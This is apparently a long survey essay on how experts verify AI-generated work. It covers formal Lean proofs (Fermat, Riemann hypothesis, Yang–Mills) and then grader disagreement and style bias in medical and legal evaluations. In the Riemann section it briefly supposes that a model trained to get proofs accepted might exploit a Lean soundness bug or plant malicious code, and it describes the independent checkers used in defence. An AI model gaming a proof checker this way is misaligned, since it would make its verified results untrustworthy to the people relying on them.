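*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this check by hand, but it has so many steps that it calls for a computer.

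A Lean file contains a theorem statement and its proof. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement exactly as written. It can't check that the statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to read the statement.

The Xena post illustrates the risk with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives two lines of Lean that appear to state this for all "natural numbers". But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. According to the post, any mathematician competent in Lean would spot the mistake.

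People eventually notice an error like that one, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since it may have a valid proof. If someone added the condition that a, b and c are all the same positive number, the equation would become aⁿ + aⁿ = aⁿ, which is impossible, and the proof would take a line or two. Lean would rightly accept that proof, even though it would establish almost nothing about Fermat's theorem.

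Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the Xena post counts about 38, or one in eight, for which the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Readers therefore can't assume that Lean code accompanying a paper checks its main result.

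The amount of reading left for the expert depends on how much of the vocabulary already exists in Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts check carefully. Anything that Mathlib lacks needs a new definition, and an error in a definition changes what the theorem says. The Xena post, from 12 November 2026, and the Lean community's statement on the Riemann hypothesis give a sense of the range:

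| Theorem or conjecture | Code beyond Mathlib that defines the statement |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines |

The 5,600 lines for the classification include definitions of most of the 26 sporadic groups, which do not belong to any of the infinite families on the list. The definitions come from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated code. When the Xena post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully.

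The post argues that the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the classification would be false and nobody could have proved it. This doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list that admits too much is easier to prove complete. Group theorists can therefore still do useful checking, but they have to read 5,600 lines instead of 43.1 million.

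### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came without a paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

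The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that it met four criteria, which come from the Xena post:

| What someone has to establish | How the community established it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the right one | The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
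| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Volunteers isolated Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem |
| The proof is valid | Lean's own kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepted it, and so did several independently written checkers |

Only the statement required a judgment about number theory, and specialists had made that judgment before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement. The people who wrote the statement were not trying to get this proof accepted, so unlike a model's developer who writes both the statement and the proof, they had no reason to make the statement easier to prove.

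The other three checks require computing power and some skill with software, so a non-expert in number theory can do them. The hardware can still be an obstacle. The Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and finished only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The checkers also need to be trustworthy. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let an invalid proof through, and a model trained to get proofs accepted might find and exploit such a flaw. The community responded with checkers written separately in different programming languages. Formal proofs that assume set theory show that two of these checkers will never accept an invalid proof. The community also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files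 could not reach.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo of five theorems, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Rubinstein explained why each formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by these hypotheses, then used computers to compile all 175,187 files and look for unproved assumptions. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of check a day later.

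The proof was thus known to be correct before people could follow it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from several AI models. Its second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Lean has verified the theorem, but specialists still have to work out which ideas make the proof succeed and whether they are useful elsewhere.

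### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's October 2026 proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory gave outside experts much more to judge. It shows that the theory, which underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, introduces the group, chaired by the physicist David Gross, that took on the result.

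The backgrounds of its five committee members show how specialised the task was. Michael Douglas had recently worked on a similar formalization. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used Lean to construct a much simpler quantum field theory, one without interactions, and to prove that it satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, which are partly named after another committee member, Arthur Jaffe.

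On 3 November, the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

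A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the original proof would have had no reason to doubt it, because every step was valid. The committee members noticed the gap because they knew which properties a theory must have to count as Yang–Mills theory. They could also work out what else to require, which is harder than recognising that a familiar statement looks right. For the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists had already done the equivalent work.

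The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean can't detect this omission because attribution doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. Finding it required people who knew the literature well enough to recognise the construction's source. A grader asked only whether the proof was correct would have had no place to record it.

The checking took time, and physicists disagreed about whether the committee should have kept OpenAI's material private in the meantime. Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay so that the public could read a proof together with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they accepted that the wider physics community should set such a policy, and until it does, they will release submissions immediately. On 25 November, they published the rest of OpenAI's material, marked every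 item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew about.

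## Why experts disagree about the same answer

The Yang–Mills committee could compare OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones. Most specialist answers can't be checked that way, and experts who grade the same answer often reach different verdicts. The specialists who compared AI-written research reports agreed on 55% of pairs. On most types of question, the law professors agreed about as often as would be expected if they simply shared a preference for one AI system. The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Coaching can correct a grader who is too strict, but it does little when equally strict graders react differently to the same case.

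### How often physicians split

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Satya Borgohain and Roy Mariathas, February 2026) analyses the 60,896 marks that physicians gave on individual HealthBench criteria. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders from the pool of 186 physicians. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

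Treating every case as having two graders gives a rough kappa:

chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646
κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

If the physicians had guessed at random with the same pass rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. They actually disagreed a little over a third less often than that.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variance in the marks each possible source explains.

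| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician was applying | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physician's identity explains very little of whether an answer passes, because most of the 186 physicians passed answers at similar rates. The criterion explains more, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, but it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

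The paper attributes the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. Its statistical model has no term for the answer, so that figure combines disagreement between physicians with real differences in answer quality. The kappa calculation can roughly separate the two. A kappa of 0.36 means that about 36% of the variance lies between cases and 64% between physicians grading the same case. The criterion accounts for about 16 of the 36 points, which leaves about 20 for differences in answer quality. The other 61 or so of the 81.8 points come from physicians seeing the same case differently for reasons other than general strictness.

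### Level noise and pattern noise

In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish two ways in which professionals' judgments vary when they ought to match. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies the distinction to radiation oncology. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, such as one oncologist always marking out a larger area for treatment than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases, such as certain kinds of tumour. The two combine as

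system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Suppose two physicians grade the same 100 answers. If one passes 90 and the other passes 70, all among those 90, they disagree on 20 answers, and strictness explains all 20. If instead each passes 80 and they fail only ten answers in common, they also disagree on 20, but neither is stricter. Coaching the stricter physician or adjusting their marks would fix the first problem but not the second, where the two physicians already pass the same number of answers.

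Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement among the HealthBench physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the share of cases on which physicians disagreed fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Their variance estimates imply that if all 186 physicians had been equally strict, the share would have fallen only from 22.5% to about 21.6%. Rewording the criteria might not help much either. Physicians disagreed slightly more over criteria phrased as value judgments than over factual or procedural ones, but the wording and length of the criterion and the length of the answer together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

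Pattern noise can be lasting (stable pattern noise) or temporary (occasion noise). *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor with stable pattern noise who, after once missing a diagnosis in a farmer, sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The same doctor would show occasion noise by dismissing another patient's chest pain because the clinic is running late.

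Occasion noise, the inconsistency in one person's judgments of the same case, can be large. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same written cases at different times. On 12 of the 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the responses reversed. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement among those physicians comes from occasion noise.

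The reason experts disagree matters when a project decides whether to pay for more graders. Extra graders average out lapses of attention. They also average out lasting differences of opinion, but the result may be a compromise that no expert holds.

### When strictness does matter

Level noise isn't always small. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

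The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and they regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Some psychiatrists were also consistently stricter than others, with average ratings from 3.64 to 4.19. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than on ADHD.

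The largest gap concerned "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply set out the limits of AI help. The most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.82, while the strictest averaged 2.13 and scored 92% of the replies as exactly 2. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

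Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion wouldn't settle the disagreement, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical view. They also object to averaging the scores. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and the other gives it a 2, the average is 3, which matches neither one's standard.

The researchers argue more convincingly against averaging than against resolving the dispute. Whoever runs a mental health chatbot can decide whether it must state in every reply that it is an AI. Psychiatrists could then mark that criterion almost identically, whatever they thought of the policy. More general qualities, such as empathy, would be harder to define precisely. The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common each view is. The researchers present it only as proof that such disagreement can occur.

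### Which answers divide physicians

HealthBench includes labels for the kind of uncertainty in each conversation, which physicians agreed on in a separate exercise. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these labels with the split rates in 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
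| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians had 2.55 times the odds of disagreeing about an answer when information was missing, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. If someone asks whether a painkiller is safe without mentioning their age or other medicines, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a patient on blood thinners. When the medical evidence is unsettled, physicians may find it easy to agree that a good answer should say so.

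A second set of labels supports this. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation gave too little context and 25.8% of cases where it gave enough.

Part of the effect could come from the criteria. Physicians disagree most often, 30.0% of the time, over criteria about whether a reply asked for more information, and those criteria naturally apply to conversations with missing context. The reported comparison does not appear to adjust for this. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the patient's age and medicines to every question would help but leave most disagreements in place.

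Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the middling ones. The researchers partly guaranteed this result by measuring quality with the same marks that defined disagreement. If only one of two physicians passes an answer, it counts as both middling and disputed. The pattern remained when the researchers removed most of this overlap, but it then explained only 3.0% of the variation.

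These findings give a project only a rough guide to where it needs more graders. Borgohain and Mariathas used features such as answer length and the criterion's wording to predict which cases would split graders. Their best model ranked a split case above an agreed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

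They also found no sign that grading within one's own specialty affected disagreement, but this test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty. A language model assigned every question to a specialty, and they assumed that each physician belonged to the specialty that came up most often among the questions that physician had graded. On average, that specialty covered only 42% of the physician's cases. Many of the guesses are probably wrong, and wrong guesses would hide a real benefit. The researchers say they could have missed one.

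### When the answer key is uncertain

Expert disagreement also affects tests that seem to have a correct answer, because the answer key is often just what most experts said. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences by treating an expert as a biased coin.

Suppose three of five doctors see a disease on a scan and two don't, so the key records the disease. If a sixth doctor resembles the other five, that doctor has a 60% chance of matching the key. In general,

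expected accuracy of an expert = p
expected accuracy of a random labeller = 1 / number of possible labels

where p is the share of experts who back the majority answer. On a yes-or-no question, a random labeller scores 50%. At p = 0.6, an expert who labels 100 scans has about one chance in 60,000 of matching the key on 80 or more. At p = 0.9, the chance is 99%. A low score can therefore mean that the experts who wrote the key disagreed, and not that the expert taking the test lacks skill.

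Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had supplied the key for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and three others took the test. The three matched the key 95% of the time where the five had been unanimous, but only 63% of the time where the five had split 3–2. Several AI models took the same test. These are the results for "support devices", meaning hardware such as pacemakers and tubes:

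| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

On a test made up of the images with a 3–2 split, Gemini 3 would look nearly as good as a radiologist, but on the unanimous images it was 26 points behind. The effect was strongest for support devices. For lung opacity, a cloudy area on the image, the gap grew only from 3 points to 7. Uncertain answer keys can also put models in the wrong order. The older Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 where the key was uncertain and worse where it was certain.

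The weaker graders in this study were models, but the arithmetic applies to any grader. If non-experts score nearly as well as experts in a study, the questions may be ones that experts can't agree on. Readers can check how often the experts matched the answer key. If they scored only 60% to 70% on yes-or-no questions, the test probably couldn't have detected much of a gap between experts and non-experts.

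The argument assumes that the right answer is whatever most experts choose. But when a biopsy later settles the diagnosis, an expert in the minority can turn out to be right. A subspecialist may be most valuable on the scans that divide other radiologists, yet an answer key based on majority vote would mark the subspecialist wrong whenever most of the others were mistaken. So although unanimous cases are the best place to tell strong graders from weak ones, they may not show everything that expertise adds.

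An uncertain answer key is also different from a faulty one. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited a test in which models calculate medical scores. They concluded that at least 27% of the recorded answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Those errors can be corrected because a calculation has a correct result, but checking the arithmetic can't settle a 3–2 split among experts.

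### Consensus labels

Many projects still need a single label for each answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten physicians labeled answers for MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 questions. The questions come from flashcards that German medical students use to revise, and each has one gap to fill. Five language models filled the gaps, and the physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. They could see the flashcard's own answer and did not confer.

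All ten physicians graded the same 200 questions. Pairs of them agreed on 84.1% of answers, with an average kappa of 0.61. That kappa is well above the 0.36 for HealthBench, although differences in pass rates make the comparison rough. A missing word is easier to judge than a long reply to a patient, especially when graders can see a reference answer.

For the other 3,600 questions, two physicians graded each answer, and the tenth physician voted on questions where at least one answer had no majority. After the first two grades, 2,770 of the 18,000 answers had no majority, and the tenth physician's vote settled 2,537 of them. Across the whole benchmark, 374 of 19,000 answers (2.0%) ended without a consensus.

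The physicians did not necessarily come to agree on the other 98%. When two physicians split on a yes-or-no verdict, a third vote always produces a majority unless the third physician abstains. Elangovan and colleagues point out that a deciding vote is just one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might have decided the other way. MedQADE keeps every physician's verdict beside the consensus label, so its users will be able to see which labels rest on a 2–1 vote.

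Larger panels give steadier labels. On the 200 shared questions, a single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.61 between pairs. The same happens with averaged ratings. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. The reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the eight to ten experts who rated each session would raise it to between 0.67 and 0.78. On the fifth scale, a single expert's reliability was 0.03, and it stayed low after averaging. The simulated clients showed little resistance or ambivalence, so the experts had almost nothing on which to judge how the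 counsellor handled it.

Letting judges abstain also improves a consensus, because it keeps guesses out of the vote. The typical physician in MedQADE abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two LLM judges that agreed most with the physicians never abstained.

### Simpler grading tasks

Another approach is to have graders judge one sentence at a time instead of the whole answer. For *CQA-EVAL* (2025), Bologna, Pan and colleagues hired six physicians to grade 300 answers to real patients' questions, written by a physician, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Three physicians graded each answer. They judged half of their answers as a whole and the other half sentence by sentence, up to six sentences per answer. The figures below are Randolph's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, assuming that guessers would pick each option equally often.

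| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Explains the risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

(The ranges cover two ways of combining the sentence grades.)

Splitting the answer into sentences made the physicians agree more about correctness but much less about relevance. A physician can judge whether a sentence about a drug's side effects is true without reading the rest, but its relevance depends on the question and the surrounding sentences. Neither method worked well for risks, probably because omissions are hard to spot. Randolph's kappa can be high when graders pass nearly everything, so the high figures for correctness are partly due to how few sentences were wrong.

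Grading six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for grading the whole answer. Grading three sentences gave nearly the same ratings as grading six and took about as long as grading the whole answer. However, sampling could miss a sentence that contains a dangerous dose, so it is better suited to comparing models than to approving individual answers.

Bologna and colleagues also had the physicians grade six answers a second time. When judging whole answers, the physicians gave the same verdict 97% of the time on correctness but only 47% of the time on risks. Six answers are too few for a firm estimate, but if physicians can't reproduce their own verdicts on risk, they are likely to disagree with each other too.

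The same two graders can agree well on one quality and badly on another. In *What Users Cannot See*, the two clinically trained raters had a kappa of 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the person and 0.40 on how much it endorsed what the person had said. Measuring agreement separately for each quality in a pilot would show which ones need a clearer definition or more graders. Jafari and colleagues recommend using such measurements to choose how to combine grades, instead of averaging everything by default.

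### Reporting the split

Where experts still disagree, a project can publish the disagreement alongside the grades. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for cases with high and low agreement, along with the number of cases and graders in each group. Readers can then distinguish a model that disagreed with every expert from one that agreed with the minority.

Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin, so that each rating can be labeled with an approach such as "safety first". A crisis line could then give more weight to ratings from psychiatrists whose approach fits its work. This is harder for a general chatbot, where it may be unclear whether a user is curious or in danger. For the topics that divide experts most, the researchers suggest that a system respond more cautiously or pass the conversation to a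 person.

A pass rate depends on how a project counts split verdicts. If two physicians had graded every HealthBench case, both would have passed about 66% of cases, and at least one would have passed about 88%. A hospital that screens replies before patients see them might reasonably use the first figure, since one physician's objection is enough reason to recheck a reply.

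## Whether expertise protects against surface cues

If two physicians both favour longer replies, their agreement will hide the bias. Experts should be less swayed than non-experts by length, layout and confident wording, because they are better able to judge what an answer says.

### What the hypothesis predicts

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns graders' choices into scores, helps to make the claim precise. Researchers often add a term for style to it. In a simplified form,

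log-odds of choosing A over B = c × (A's lead in correctness) + s × (A's lead in surface appeal)

Here c is how strongly graders respond to correctness, and s is how strongly they respond to surface cues. The strict hypothesis is that experts have a smaller s. But experts with the same s could still make fewer style-driven mistakes if they had a larger c. They would like a long answer as much as anyone, but a wrong dose would matter more to them than the length. The distinction matters when both answers are correct, because the correctness term is then zero and only a small s protects against surface cues.

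Researchers could test whether expertise protects against surface cues by taking right and wrong answers, rewriting each to be longer, tidier or more confident without changing its claims, and showing the versions to experts and non-experts. Suppose a confident rewrite of a wrong answer about a drug raises acceptance from 40% to 60% among the public, but only from 10% to 12% among pharmacists. That would support the hypothesis that expertise protects. If acceptance among pharmacists instead rose from 10% to 30%, they would still accept the wrong answer less often than the public, but the confident wording would have swayed them at least as much.

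Most published studies lack half of this design. They either leave the style of the answers alone or recruit only one kind of grader.

### Length and the law professors

Law professors, a single group of judges, preferred AI answers to their colleagues' about three times out of four. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer from its words and sentence structure, ignoring its meaning. They then estimated how scoring higher than the competing answer on each feature changed the log-odds that a professor would choose it.

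| Feature | Change in log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.63 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| Confident tone | +0.06 | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| Reasoning nuance | +0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| Structural organisation | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Legal anchors | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.03 |
| Clarity | −0.26 | −0.39 to −0.13 |
| Pedagogical support | −0.37 | −0.51 to −0.24 |

Length was the only feature associated with winning more often. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise evenly matched rival would have a 65% chance of winning. "Clarity" was a standard reading-ease score, which favours short words and sentences, and the professors tended to choose the text that scored as harder to read. "Pedagogical support" combined question marks with phrases that guide a student step by step. Confident tone made no detectable difference.

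The researchers then used all seven features to predict how often the AI answers would win. The AI answers consistently won more often than predicted, especially where the predicted win rate was lowest. Salinas and colleagues think the remaining advantage probably comes at least partly from content. It could also come from aspects of style that the seven features miss, such as a smooth rhythm.

These estimates can't show that length caused anyone to choose an answer. For example, one question asked which provision of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, covers promissory estoppel and what a plaintiff has to prove. (Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises because the other person relied on them.) An answer that lists every requirement will be both longer and better than one that lists half of them. Because the analysis had no measure of content, choosing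 the better answer would look like a preference for length. The researchers warn against a causal reading.

The study also had no students or other lay judges, so nobody knows whether the figure for non-experts would be higher or lower than 0.63. Yang and colleagues did vary length directly, by having a model lengthen the weaker legal answers, but only attorneys judged the results. Members of the public rated ChatGPT's legal advice above lawyers', but they saw each piece of advice in only one style. None of these legal studies tests the hypothesis.

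### Two early experiments with altered answers

For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some answers were correct, while others contained deliberate factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The judges were 377 American crowdworkers and 20 "experts", who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

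The researchers scored the versions with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The table shows how many points each altered version fell below the correct 100-word answer and the share of contests the correct answer would be expected to win.

| Altered version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but about 50 words long | 121 points (67%) | 133 points (68%) |
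| Several major factual errors | 66 points (59%) | 270 points (83%) |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 points (61%) | 54 points (58%) |

Experts and crowdworkers penalised a short correct answer about equally, but the experts penalised major errors four times as heavily. As a result, the crowdworkers ranked a long answer full of major errors above a short correct one, while the experts ranked the short correct one higher. In the formula, the experts had a larger c but not a clearly smaller s.

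This is weak evidence about domain experts because Wu and Aji had removed the questions that needed specialised knowledge, and a master's degree doesn't make someone an expert on stress. The major errors were also obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day.

The result for length is uncertain too. The experts were the least biased towards longer text by the researchers' count of choices. But their ratings favoured the long version by an average of 154 points across the six pairs of long and short versions, compared with 93 for the crowdworkers. The two measures may disagree because the experts made only 200 comparisons and declared more ties.

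In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied confident wording. They instructed five language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in an assertive or a cautious tone, and in simple or complex language. Native English-speaking crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers, acting as the "expert" judges, marked a subset themselves.

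The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. Complex language did not noticeably change the crowdworkers' error counts.

A separate check by Hosking and colleagues suggests how style can affect a factual grade. They showed some crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different question. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's statements less true, but the crowdworkers also marked it as less factual. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence the individual marks.

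The experiment can't show that experts resist assertive wording, because it used the researchers' own marks to count the crowdworkers' mistakes. If an assertive tone had led the researchers to overlook errors too, the study would have missed those errors. The models also wrote new text for each tone, so the assertive and cautious answers differed in content as well as tone.

### Scientists and the wording of research claims

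A more recent experiment recruited real specialists and varied only the wording of the findings. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, wrote 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals in three ways each. One version was a generic, a sweeping statement in the present tense, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The others used the past tense or a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 for how broadly it applied, how credible it was and how much impact it would have on them.

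Peters and colleagues predicted that wording would affect scientists less than laypeople, but in several comparisons it affected them more. Their 240 experts had graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and their 192 laypeople had at most an undergraduate degree, often in a scientific field. Changing a generic claim to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how broadly it applied by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' ratings by 0.24 points more. It also raised both groups of experts' confidence in the claim more than laypeople's.

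This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears, because tense and hedging aren't purely surface cues. "Statins reduced the risk" describes what happened in a trial, whereas "statins reduce the risk" makes a claim about people in general. A scientist who rates the two differently may be reading carefully. The experiment also included no false conclusions, so it can't show which readers would miss an error in a confident sentence.

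The lay participants rated generics as more credible and more widely applicable than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did, which is a reason to worry about lay graders. AI answers may well contain many generics. When asked to choose the best wording for a finding, ChatGPT-5 picked the generic 52% of the time, while only 6% of the human participants did.

### Clinicians and researchers as voters

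On MedArena, a site open only to clinicians, users ask their own questions and choose between two models' answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, analysed 1,571 preferences and found that the amounts of bold text and of lists were significantly related to which answer won, so layout seems to matter to clinicians too.

Winning answers in MedArena were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for losing ones, but length had almost no effect once the researchers accounted for formatting and which model wrote each answer. They conclude that style hardly changes the ranking of models. The rankings with and without the adjustment correlate at 0.96, although the top model dropped to third place. MedArena has no lay voters, so it can't show whether clinicians resist these cues better than patients would.

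Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers on SciArena, a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. Bold text, bullet points and emojis can sway voters, so the team tells the competing models to write plain text and has another model tidy the formatting before anyone votes. The votes therefore can't show whether researchers would have resisted those cues.

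Citations stay visible, and *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that on another platform, ScienceArena, the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" on votes about literature reviews. The number is more than a surface cue in that task, because a review that cites five papers probably has gaps.

Length can sway non-experts toward longer or shorter answers, depending on the task. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compared 50 reasons that experts gave for their choices with 50 from crowdworkers. Experts mentioned completeness about twice as often. The crowdworkers, who had judged answers from WebGPT, an early web-searching model, tended to favour short, specific answers even when these might be incomplete.

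Medicine still seems to lack a direct test of whether expertise protects against surface cues. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians, mostly residents, rate AI answers to patients' questions. The laypeople rated every model favourably and hardly distinguished between them. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. This suggests that ease of reading and medical quality can push a lay grader toward different answers, but the study did not test this by restyling the answers.

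In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives rated AI-written simplifications of medical reports above human ones. So did one of the two expert reviewers, a sports scientist, while the other, a geriatrician, saw no significant difference. With only one reviewer from each field, it's impossible to tell whether their ratings differed because of expertise or personal taste.

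Length can also complicate experts' ratings. Three physiotherapists in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* compared a human answer of about 55 words with an AI answer of about 290. They gave the human answer a median rating of 2 for comprehensiveness and the AI answer a 5, and they also rated the AI answer higher for accuracy. A longer answer can cover more, so these ratings don't necessarily show a bias. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of studies on empathy, describes a study that varied the length of ChatGPT's answers. Medical students' ratings of the full answers differed significantly from their ratings of health professionals' answers, but their ratings of the brief answers did not. Medical students are near-experts at best, and the comparison had no lay group.

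### HealthBench's penalty for length

Rubrics written by experts do not remove the advantage of length, because a reply that mentions everything will usually collect more points. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of clinicians' tasks, corrects for this with a fixed charge. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the rule, for scores between 0 and 1:

adjusted score = rubric score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

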